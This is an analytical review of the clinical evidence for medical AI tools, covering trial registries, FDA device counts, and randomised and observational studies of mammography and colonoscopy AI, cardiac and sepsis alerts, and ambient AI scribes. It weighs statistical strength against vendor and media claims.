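Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, started with trials instead of products. He ran a broad keyword search of ClinicalTrials.gov and used a language model, Claude, to identify which studies involved AI. He used a second model, Gemini, to check the doubtful cases, and manual review for those that remained unclear. By the end of April 2026, the register held 8,532 AI studies.

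The term "registered trial" covers many kinds of study. Nearly half of the studies (49%) are observational. Retrospective validation studies account for 3,259 (38%) and silent trials for another 1,802 (21%), which leaves about 3,470 studies in which the AI could affect anyone's care.

About 2,600 of the 8,532 studies (30.5%) are randomised, but some of these don't test an AI tool. Rokach separates trials in which AI is part of the treatment from those in which researchers only use AI to analyse the data. In a trial of a new heart drug, for example, investigators might use machine learning to work out which patients responded best. Because the trial randomises patients to the drug, it doesn't test whether the software improves care. Rokach doesn't report how many trials are of this kind, so the number of randomised trials of AI tools could be well below 2,600.

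The definition of AI is also broad. About 130 of the studies are about automated insulin delivery for diabetes. Much of that field uses model-predictive control, an engineering method that predates the current AI boom and does not require machine learning.

Some of the specialty labels look wrong. Rokach assigns 1,994 studies to ear, nose and throat medicine, more than to cancer and nearly five times as many as to radiology. He attributes this to the large number of AI systems for endoscopy and hearing tests, but a labelling error seems likelier. For example, a search for the abbreviation "ENT" may also have picked up "patient" and "treatment". Such errors would affect the figures for individual specialties but not the total.

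The median study enrols 193 people, and 35% enrol fewer than 100. Samples this small can be enough to detect an effect on a surrogate or process outcome, but they are far too small for deaths or hospital admissions.

Many results are also still to come. About 3,450 studies (40%) were recruiting, about to start or following up patients when Rokach counted them. The randomised share of new registrations fell to 26% in 2021–2023 and recovered to about 34% in 2025. Roughly 1,230 studies were registered in 2025, about 420 of them randomised, so the number of published trials should rise considerably over the next few years.

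### Papers on imaging trials

Stanford HAI found 536 papers in 2025 that reported prospective trials of AI for medical imaging, up from 417 in 2024 and two in 2011. The growth is evidence that researchers are moving beyond old records. But a prospective trial need not be randomised, and many of the models tested will never be sold. One trial can also produce several papers. MASAI, for example, produced separate papers on its safety analysis, cancer detection results and interval cancer results.

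Abulibdeh and colleagues linked three trials to 1,059 radiology devices authorised by the FDA, while journals published more than 500 papers on imaging trials in a single year. The search method and the counting of papers explain part of the gap. Much of the rest probably reflects who runs the trials. Universities and other non-profit institutions sponsor 83% of the studies that Rokach counted, while companies sponsor 94% of those that Abulibdeh and colleagues counted. Academic researchers often test their own model in their own hospital and then move on to the next one, and a company may sell a similar product that has never been in a trial.

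### Studies of language models

*Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites widely quoted figures on language models from the State of Clinical AI report by ARISE, a research network based at Stanford and Harvard. According to the report, nearly half of more than 500 studies tested models on questions like those in medical exams, and only 5% used real patient data.

Stanford HAI presents this as ARISE's own count, but Handler credits it to a review that Bedi and colleagues published in JAMA in 2025. The source matters because the review covered 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024, when most researchers were trying out the first versions of ChatGPT. It describes an early stage of research on language models and does not cover imaging software or risk predictors.

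Later reviews of single specialties found that more studies used real patient data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025), 45 of 187 studies (24%) did, and another 48 gave too little detail to tell. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026), 32% of 31 studies did. These specialties may differ from the rest of medicine, but the 5% figure is probably out of date.

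Even a much higher percentage would not mean that there were many trials, because a study counts as using real patient data even if researchers only paste old case notes into a chatbot and grade its answers. Most of the infectious disease studies with real data were retrospective. The percentage therefore measures how often researchers have reached the first stage of testing, while the other counts mostly measure later stages.

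### Why the counts disagree

The table shows how differently the five counts would treat a single large trial of a product on the market.

| Source | What it counts | Result | Does it include MASAI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Authorised devices linked to a registered trial | 34 of 1,357 | Almost certainly not |
| Windecker and colleagues | Authorised devices with a randomised study in their FDA documents | 12 of 903 | Only if the company cited it |
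| Rokach | Registered studies that involve AI | 8,532 | It should, since the trial is on the register |
| Stanford HAI | Papers on prospective trials of imaging AI in 2025 | 536 | Yes |
| Bedi and colleagues | Studies of language models in healthcare | 519 | No |

A better count would start with a list of products in use and search both the register and the journals for each one by name, regardless of where the trial took place or who paid for it. None of these five counts was done that way. The FDA-based counts start with products but rely mainly on company documents to identify trials. The others start with studies and don't show which ones tested a product that a hospital can buy.

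### Software that needs no authorisation

The biggest omission from the most quoted count of evidence is software that never goes through the FDA. In *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, only 15 of the 1,357 FDA entries (1.1%) are tools for clinical workflow and information management, so the count leaves out almost all of the area that attracts the largest share of US digital health funding.

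Risk predictors that use health records are nearly absent too. Carey reports that only three of the 736 devices use such records. Abulibdeh and colleagues use Epic's sepsis model as a leading example of a tool that failed in practice, but their count includes very few products of that type.

By September 2026 the FDA's list contained 1,614 AI devices, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Counts of authorised devices therefore exclude AI scribes, OpenEvidence and ChatGPT, the tools that have spread fastest. There are trials of generative AI, including the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues examined, but there is no similar list of products to compare them with.

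Even for software that does need authorisation, the list is incomplete. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA says it is not exhaustive. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, explain that the agency identifies devices mainly by AI-related terms in their summaries, so it can miss a product whose maker describes the technology differently.

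### Unpublished studies and devices without AI

Companies also have unpublished studies, which Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge they may have undercounted. It is hard to know how much this matters. A company would normally want customers to see a favourable trial, so the unpublished studies are probably less favourable on average than the published ones. Some products may not have been studied at all. In Windecker and colleagues' sample, 218 devices (24%) had explicitly had no clinical study before authorisation, according to their documents.

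The counts also can't show that AI devices are tested less than other medical devices, because none of them includes a comparison group. Abulibdeh and colleagues list this among their limitations, but they also write that drugs and implantable devices, unlike AI tools, need proof of clinical impact before adoption. This is broadly right for new drugs but too simple for implants. Windecker and colleagues found six implanted devices that contained AI, and all six had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, the same route most devices without AI take. A low rate of trials may therefore reflect how the United States regulates devices in general. If so, rules aimed only at AI would leave most of the problem in place.

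Finally, every count treats a product used by thousands of hospitals the same as one that nobody has bought. If hospitals mostly chose the few tools that had been through good trials, the share of patients exposed to untested AI would be much smaller than the share of untested products. The adoption figures give little reason to expect this, since the fastest-spreading tools are among those with the fewest trials. But nobody can calculate the share of patients without knowing how often hospitals use each authorised device, which the FDA's list doesn't record.

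## What have trials of imaging and prediction tools found?

In randomised trials, software that reads medical images has usually helped doctors find more disease, but few of the trials were long or large enough to show whether patients live longer. Results for prediction tools have been less consistent. One large trial found fewer deaths and another found no benefit. The best-known reports of lives saved from sepsis come from non-randomised studies.

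### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software scored each woman's images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read about 90% of examinations, and two read the riskiest. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) reports that AI-supported reading cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

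The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. Most women in the AI group had their scans read by one radiologist instead of two, so the researchers wanted to rule out a large increase in missed cancers and set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim, since the interval rules out an increase of more than 18%, just within the 20% margin.

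The same confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Several accounts of the trial omit this. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), an outside radiologist calls the 12% fall clinically relevant. The difference is about 82 cancers compared with 93, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance alone about four times in ten. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at stage T2 or higher (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

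Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it rises if screening finds more cancers of any kind, including harmless ones. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, so the rates can be converted into approximate counts.

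| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 339 | 264 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 421 | 357 |

Radiologists found about 75 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screen. Allowing for chance, most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared in that time. Some would have been found at the next screen, perhaps at a more advanced stage. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case they were overdiagnosed and treating them did only harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers point to real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. The next screening round would be more informative,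 because if AI simply found cancers earlier, the AI group should have correspondingly fewer of them next time.

None of the trial's published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. The argument that AI will reduce these deaths is indirect. It relies on mammography screening saving lives and on AI finding more cancers at screening without a large increase in the ones it misses. A direct test may never happen because it would need so many participants. If 1 in 1,000 women in the control group died of breast cancer during follow-up and AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 1.5 million women in each group to detect the difference reliably.

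### Will the result hold elsewhere?

MASAI tested one AI product on one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Such a system may need adjusting before it is used elsewhere. When Google ran its mammography software live at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to recalibrate the software's thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

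The comparator also matters. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI cannot replace a second reading. The closest evidence comes from AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which radiologists working alone found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines this result with those of MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The pooled estimate is a 13% increase in detection, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The review advises against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

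A much larger British trial, EDITH, is due to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres between May 2026 and November 2028, according to its ISRCTN register entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The trial will randomise clinic days to one of three arrangements: double reading as usual, AI in place of the second reader, or AI that decides whether one or two people read the images. It will also randomly assign each centre one of several approved products, so the results won't depend on a single company's software. The main outcomes are cancer detection and recalls for further tests. The investigators will later count interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screen, which should give a better idea of how much of the extra detection is overdiagnosis.

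### A larger study without randomisation

The German PRAIM study covered 463,094 women, more than four times as many as MASAI, at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's images. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared women for whom at least one radiologist used AI with women for whom neither did. They report 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%.

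The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and their worklist already showed a tag on examinations that the software considered normal. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual program, which had better zoom functions, for the rest. As a result, the AI group contained too many healthy women. The researchers learned of this from feedback sessions during the study and had to replace their planned analysis. The new analysis gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on which pair of radiologists read them and the software's tag.

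| | Raw, with AI | Raw, without AI | Adjusted, with AI | Adjusted, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and reverses both results for recalls. A likely reason for the reversal is that radiologists who recall many women also used the AI viewer more often. The radiologists' habit of using AI for normal-looking images can't explain it, because that should have produced fewer recalls in the AI group, and the raw data show more. It was right to adjust for differences between radiologists, but the conclusion about recalls therefore depends on a statistical model.

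Eisemann and colleagues tested the model with a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. They found a difference of 0.8% and took this to mean that no bias remained. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could have missed a bias more than half the size of the reported benefit.

Some of the study's evidence doesn't depend on comparing the groups. The software showed an alert when a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepted 1,077 and went on to find 204 cancers, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, and radiologists who expect an alert may look less carefully. Even so, the software very likely helped find some cancers that would otherwise have been missed.

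The software's contribution is less certain. More than half of the adjusted increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that don't always become invasive cancer. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, which was not statistically significant, and the paper has no data on interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, the company that makes the software, call for urgent efforts to add AI to screening guidelines. MASAI provides stronger support for that change, although it included only a quarter as many women.

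### More polyps, but fewer cancers?

Dozens of randomised trials have tested colonoscopy software. They usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can turn into cancer). Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it, and another of 1,058 patients in which it was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it.

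Much of the gain in detection came from small adenomas. In the trial of 685 patients, the share found to have an adenoma of 5 mm or less was 33.7% with AI and 26.5% without. For adenomas of 6 to 9 mm, the shares were 10.6% and 5.8%. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

Guideline panels disagree about this evidence. In 2025, a panel convened by the medical journal BMJ suggested against routine use of AI in colonoscopy, while the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way. The disagreement is mostly about how much patients benefit when doctors find an extra polyp. Doctors who find more adenomas tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, which is why the detection rate became a measure of quality. But those doctors may also be more careful in other ways, and most tiny adenomas never become cancer.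 Each one still has to be removed, with a small risk of bleeding, and the patient may need another colonoscopy sooner. Whether a panel thinks the extra procedures are justified depends on whether it expects them to prevent cancer, especially when the polyps are very small. Trials that stop on the day of the colonoscopy can't show whether they do.

Doctors may also come to depend on the software. In a study published in 2025, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the drop may have another cause, such as doctors using AI for the patients most likely to have polyps and leaving fewer to find in the rest. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs confirmation. If routine AI use did cause the drop, the loss of 6 percentage points is still smaller than the gains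 of roughly 9 and 14 points in the two trials, so patients would be better off when the software was running but worse off when it broke down or their doctor moved to a clinic without it.

### Trials in heart disease

Trials of heart tools cover a wider range of outcomes. The table gives results from eight of the 11 trials that Hadida Barzilai and colleagues reviewed, all published between 2021 and 2024.

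| Tool and country | Patients | Result with AI, compared with usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert for high risk of death, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), Taiwan | 15,965 | 3.6% died within 90 days, against 4.3% |
| ECG alert for a major heart attack, Taiwan | 43,234 | Blocked artery opened in 82 minutes, against 96 |
| ECG alert for a weak heart, United States | 22,641 | 2.1% diagnosed, against 1.6% |
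| AI stethoscope and ECG in pregnancy and after birth, Nigeria | 1,232 | Weak heart found in 4.1%, against 2.0% |
| Risk model for irregular heartbeat, England | 23,745 | 5.6% of high-risk patients diagnosed, against 4.9% (not significant) |
| Search of old chest scans for calcium in the heart's arteries, United States | 2,113 | 51.2% prescribed statins, against 6.9% |
| Blood flow estimated from CT scans, China | 1,216 | 28.3% had an invasive test that found no blockage, against 46.2% |
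| Help with reading heart ultrasound under stress, Britain | 2,341 | Did not show non-inferiority |

The Taiwanese trial of mortality alerts has the most important result. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes software that sent physicians a report and a warning when a patient's ECG suggested a high risk of death. Deaths from any cause fell by about one for every 140 patients, although the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.70 to 0.99) only just excludes no effect. The benefit was larger among high-risk patients, of whom 16% died with the alert and 23% without it. That is what one would expect if the alerts were responsible, since low-risk patients didn't trigger them. High-risk patients with the alert also had more heart ultrasounds and were more likely to enter intensive care. Several of the investigators stood to gain financially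 from the system, which is a reason for caution.

In the English trial, 5.6% of the patients flagged by the tool as high-risk received a diagnosis, whether or not they came for the heart test they were offered. The figure in the control group, which received usual care, was 4.9%, and the difference was small enough to be chance. Among flagged patients who accepted the test, 9.4% received a diagnosis, but people who accept a test may differ from those who decline. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues give both the 5.6% and 9.4% figures but list only the higher one in their summary of results. Bristol Myers Squibb and Pfizer, which sell a blood thinner for this condition, funded the trial.

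Researchers used AI to find patients with calcified arteries, then randomly assigned whether each patient's doctor was notified. The notified group had a large increase in statin prescriptions and lower cholesterol levels than the other group. Both groups had been through the same algorithm, so the trial measured the effect of telling the doctor, not the algorithm's accuracy. It shows that doctors will act on an incidental finding if someone brings it to their attention.

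In a small Chinese trial of a handheld ECG monitor, 64% of patients with the monitor remained free of a recurrence after treatment for an irregular heartbeat, compared with 79% of those with ordinary follow-up. The most likely reason is that the monitor picked up silent recurrences that ordinary follow-up missed, which made better detection look like harm. A trial that counts diagnoses as its outcome can therefore make a tool look better or worse without any change in patients' health.

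The review states that five of the 11 trials improved clinical outcomes. That count is generous because it includes earlier diagnosis and better adherence to treatment as outcomes that matter to patients in themselves. Only the mortality-alert trial found fewer deaths. The heart attack alert saved 14 minutes, which is plausibly valuable, but the trial found no significant difference in clinical outcomes. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues also rated seven of the 11 trials at moderate or high risk of bias from funding or conflicts of interest.

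### Early warning on hospital wards

The University of Virginia trial tested CoMET, a screen that uses data from bedside heart monitors to show a continuously updated estimate of a patient's risk of deteriorating. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021) explained in the protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, that patients who deteriorate on a ward and need an emergency transfer to intensive care do badly, so earlier warning might help them. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) reported in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* that the display did not improve outcomes among the 10,422 inpatients studied.

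Poor predictions don't seem to be the reason. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded a study of CoMET's accuracy in a randomised trial with more than 10,000 patient visits. AHRQ's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Patient Deterioration During Pandemic* (2024) reports that the tool was very accurate and remained so as clinical practice changed during the pandemic.

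The Virginia result does not mean that early warning never works, since deaths did fall in the Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts.

### How deaths can appear to fall

Two sepsis alert systems have better-known results. Stanford HAI credits TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, with an 18.7% relative reduction in sepsis deaths, and COMPOSER, at the University of California San Diego, with a 17% reduction across 6,217 admissions. It dates both results to 2025, but the papers it cites are older, and neither study randomised patients or hospitals.

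The TREWS study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert waited longer. Clinicians probably respond faster on well-staffed wards and to patients with textbook symptoms, and these patients might do better anyway. They may also respond more slowly to an alert for someone who is already dying of another disease. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but hospital records capture few of the reasons a doctor ignores an alert. The reported gain of 1.85 hours in ordering antibiotics comes from the same comparison, so it partly reflects that clinicians who confirm alerts quickly also tend to order antibiotics quickly.

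Timing can also make a tool look more effective than it is. A Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 2,906 patients whose records triggered an alert. The 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours formed the AI group, and the rest formed the usual care group. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the AI group and 2.07% of the usual care group, or about 15 and 31 patients. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, could end up in the usual care group because of the arrest itself. If that happened to eight of the 31, moving them to the AI group would leave 23 arrests in each group.

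The COMPOSER study compared deaths before and after the system's launch. This design avoids sorting patients by how quickly staff responded, but other changes over the same period, including more diagnoses of mild sepsis, could have lowered the death rate. The rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, which implies a drop from about 11.2% to 9.3%. Suppose the hospital previously had 1,000 sepsis patients, of whom 112 died. If the alert led doctors to identify another 200 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survived, the rate would fall to 9.3% with the same 112 deaths. Nothing suggests that this accounts for the whole result, but it is hard to rule out with a before-and-after study.

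Studies that stagger a launch across hospitals are better, because they can separate the tool's effect from a trend common to all sites. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* analysed 164,761 admissions to three Korean hospitals that introduced a warning system at different times. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. The fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a tool that predicts arrests, since far more patients die in hospital than have a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward. The system may have helped with other conditions, but with only three hospitals and no random order of launch, other changes at the hospitals may also explain the fall. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a protocol published in October 2026, describes a planned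 stepped-wedge trial that will randomise the order.

TREWS and COMPOSER may well save lives, plausibly through earlier antibiotics. But the size of the benefit is unknown, and "18.7% fewer deaths" should carry less weight than the smaller reduction in the randomised Taiwanese trial.

### Why some tools help and others don't

Most of the tools with positive trials lead to an existing treatment. A suspicious mammogram leads to a recall, a biopsy and, if necessary, surgery, all within an existing screening programme. An alert for a major heart attack goes to a cardiologist who can open the artery. By contrast, a rising score on the CoMET display shows that something may be wrong but does not identify the disease, and staff have to work out what to do.

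Newer trials include treatment in their design. In ScreenTrustMRI, women with a normal mammogram but an AI risk score in the top 6.9% can be randomised to have an MRI scan or not. The main outcome, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, is advanced breast cancer over 27 months. The American ALERT trial notified doctors when a heart ultrasound suggested one of two severe valve diseases, both treatable with a minimally invasive procedure. More than 700 clinicians took part, and Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients* reports the outcome as a success.

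A specific treatment doesn't seem to be essential, though. The Taiwanese mortality alert didn't name a disease either, and deaths still fell. It went directly to physicians, who could order tests and move the patient to intensive care, and they did both more often. Researchers at a hospital in St. Louis were already concerned about who receives alerts in 2013, when they began a trial that sent automated warnings to a rapid response team. They had previously found that alerts sent only to the nursing units brought no demonstrable improvement, according to *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*.

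This explanation fits the trials, but there are only a few of them, and they differ in their patients, hospitals and software as well as in who gets the alert. A tool can also add little because usual care is already good. And an alert may speed up treatment without helping patients, as the lack of a clear clinical benefit from faster heart attack care suggests.

Whether staff respond is easier to measure. In the Korean study of cardiac arrest alerts, staff reassessed or treated 48% of flagged patients within a day, and the radiologists in PRAIM accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. Ignoring an alert is often the right decision, but if staff ignore half of the useful ones, the tool's average benefit is halved and a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it. A null result could then mean that the predictions weren't useful, or that they were useful but nobody acted on them.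 A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool as it stands can treat these explanations alike, but a developer needs to know which is right, because only the first is a reason to change the model. Researchers can't tell them apart unless the trial records how staff responded.

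## What have trials of note-writing tools and chatbots found?

Randomised trials have found that AI scribes save clinicians a modest amount of time and lower their burnout scores. When language models advise clinicians, reviewers rate the resulting diagnoses and plans more highly, but the largest trial in working clinics did not show that patients recovered better. A chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, but general-purpose chatbots did not help members of the public identify the condition in test cases. Most of these trials tested models that are now well behind the best available.

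### Minutes saved by scribes

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to three groups. One got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another got a rival scribe called Nabla, and the third carried on writing notes as before. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

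UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But it also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, which had no scribe, so Nabla itself saved only about 23 seconds per note. At the trial's average of about 35 visits a week, that is about 13 minutes a week. The DAX group did not clearly do better than the control group. Its estimated reduction was 1.7%, with a confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase.

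These averages include visits in which physicians did not use the scribe. Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If all the time saved with Nabla came from the visits in which it was used, the saving would be about 78 seconds for each of those visits.

A second trial found a larger effect. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reported on 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin's clinics. All of them eventually got Abridge's scribe, but they were randomly assigned to one of three start dates (an individually randomized stepped-wedge design). Over 24 weeks, the scribe cut time on notes by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) per day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

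Work outside working hours also appeared to fall by half an hour a day in the trial, but this result depended on a few extreme values. When the investigators dropped the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes persisted in a similar check, at 0.34 hours.

The most obvious reason the trials' results differ is how much people used the scribe. The typical Wisconsin participant used it for 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA. Wisconsin participants had to be willing to use the tool, complete the training and see at least 20 patients a week. A hospital that gives everyone a scribe should therefore expect a smaller effect than Wisconsin's, at least at first. The product may matter too. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians at Duke University tried two scribes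 in random order, and one saved about three minutes a day more than the other.

### Burnout without much time saved

Burnout improved in both trials. The Wisconsin participants' scores for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Their professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, rose by 0.14 points, which did not meet the trial's threshold for significance. At UCLA, scores on a 10-to-50 scale of burnout and working conditions, where higher is better, rose by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla relative to the control group. UCLA Health describes this as an improvement of about 7%.

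The reason burnout improved is less clear. The UW School of Medicine and Public Health credits less time spent on notes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DAX group at UCLA improved as much as the Nabla group without clearly saving time. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians described paying more attention to the patient and having less to keep in their heads, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if they lost the software. A doctor who doesn't have to remember a conversation until the evening may feel better even if the note takes as long to finish.

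Some of the improvement may also come from expectation. Doctors know whether they have a scribe, and burnout scores come from questionnaires. Doctors who had hoped for a scribe and got one may report feeling better for a while, and those still waiting may feel worse. The Wisconsin effect did not vary much over time, which suggests it wasn't just brief enthusiasm, but the trial lasted less than six months. The time savings don't have this problem because the record system measures them.

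### Why vendors report larger gains

Microsoft (2025) advertises five minutes saved per encounter and says that 70% of clinicians report less burnout and fatigue. According to Microsoft's *DAX Copilot* page, these figures come from the company's own survey of 879 users in July 2024. Five minutes is more than UCLA's physicians had been spending on an average note before the trial. At the most favourable end of the trial's confidence interval, DAX would have saved about 25 seconds per note, or about 75 seconds per visit with the scribe if those visits produced the whole saving.

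The survey question may have covered more than typing the note, and users are more enthusiastic than the whole group offered the tool, but these reasons alone can't explain so large a gap. People are also poor at estimating how long a routine task used to take, especially when the new way is more pleasant.

Health systems often compare clinicians before and after they get a scribe. Riverside Health in Virginia announced a 55% reduction in burnout based on an analysis of 65 clinicians, according to an Abridge news release covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia system sees improved clinician, patient experiences with Abridge partnership*. A larger study across several centres, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The same paper reports the change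 as 74% lower odds of burnout, after adjustment. Both figures are legitimate, but many readers will take the second to mean that burnout fell by about three-quarters, when the share of people affected fell by about a quarter.

Neither study had a control group, so both could have overstated the benefit. In the UCLA trial, a before-and-after comparison of doctors using Nabla would have found a saving of 41 seconds per note, nearly double the real effect, because the control group also improved. That may be because notes are shorter over the winter holidays, or because doctors work faster when they know someone is timing them. Burnout is even more likely to improve on its own, since clinicians tend to volunteer for a scribe when their paperwork is at its worst, and some would have felt better a month later anyway.

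Although randomised, the Duke trial has the same weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that both scribes reduced burnout, but every participant had a scribe, so randomisation supports only the comparison between the two products.

| Source | Comparison | Time saved | Burnout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Users' own estimates | 5 minutes per visit | 70% report less |
| Becker's Hospital Review | 65 clinicians before and after | | 55% lower |
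| *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* | Clinicians before and 30 days after | | From 51.9% to 38.8% of clinicians |
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised control group | About 23 seconds per note (Nabla), no clear saving (DAX) | Scores about 7% better |
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomised start dates | About 20 minutes per day | 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |

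Large studies with a comparison group but no randomisation have produced results closer to those of the trials. The five-centre study in which only 32% of users relied on a scribe for most visits compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues who had no scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that scribe users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction. Their time in the record system outside working hours did not change significantly. The saving was three times as large among those who used the scribe in more than half of their visits. They chose to use it that much, probably because it suited their work, so making the others use it more wouldn't necessarily triple their savings.

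Large total savings can be small per physician. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) cites a report that Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation across more than 7,000 physicians, or a little over two hours per physician for the entire period. Ekstrom gives the period as ten weeks, but the number of physicians matches a later Kaiser evaluation that covered about 2.5 million encounters. If the hours come from that evaluation, the saving was about 23 seconds per encounter, almost exactly what the UCLA trial found for Nabla.

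### Errors in the notes

The trials provide much less evidence about whether the notes are accurate. At UCLA, physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". Most were omissions or wrong pronouns. The investigators recorded one mild safety event. But physicians can only report the errors they notice, and omissions are the hardest to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

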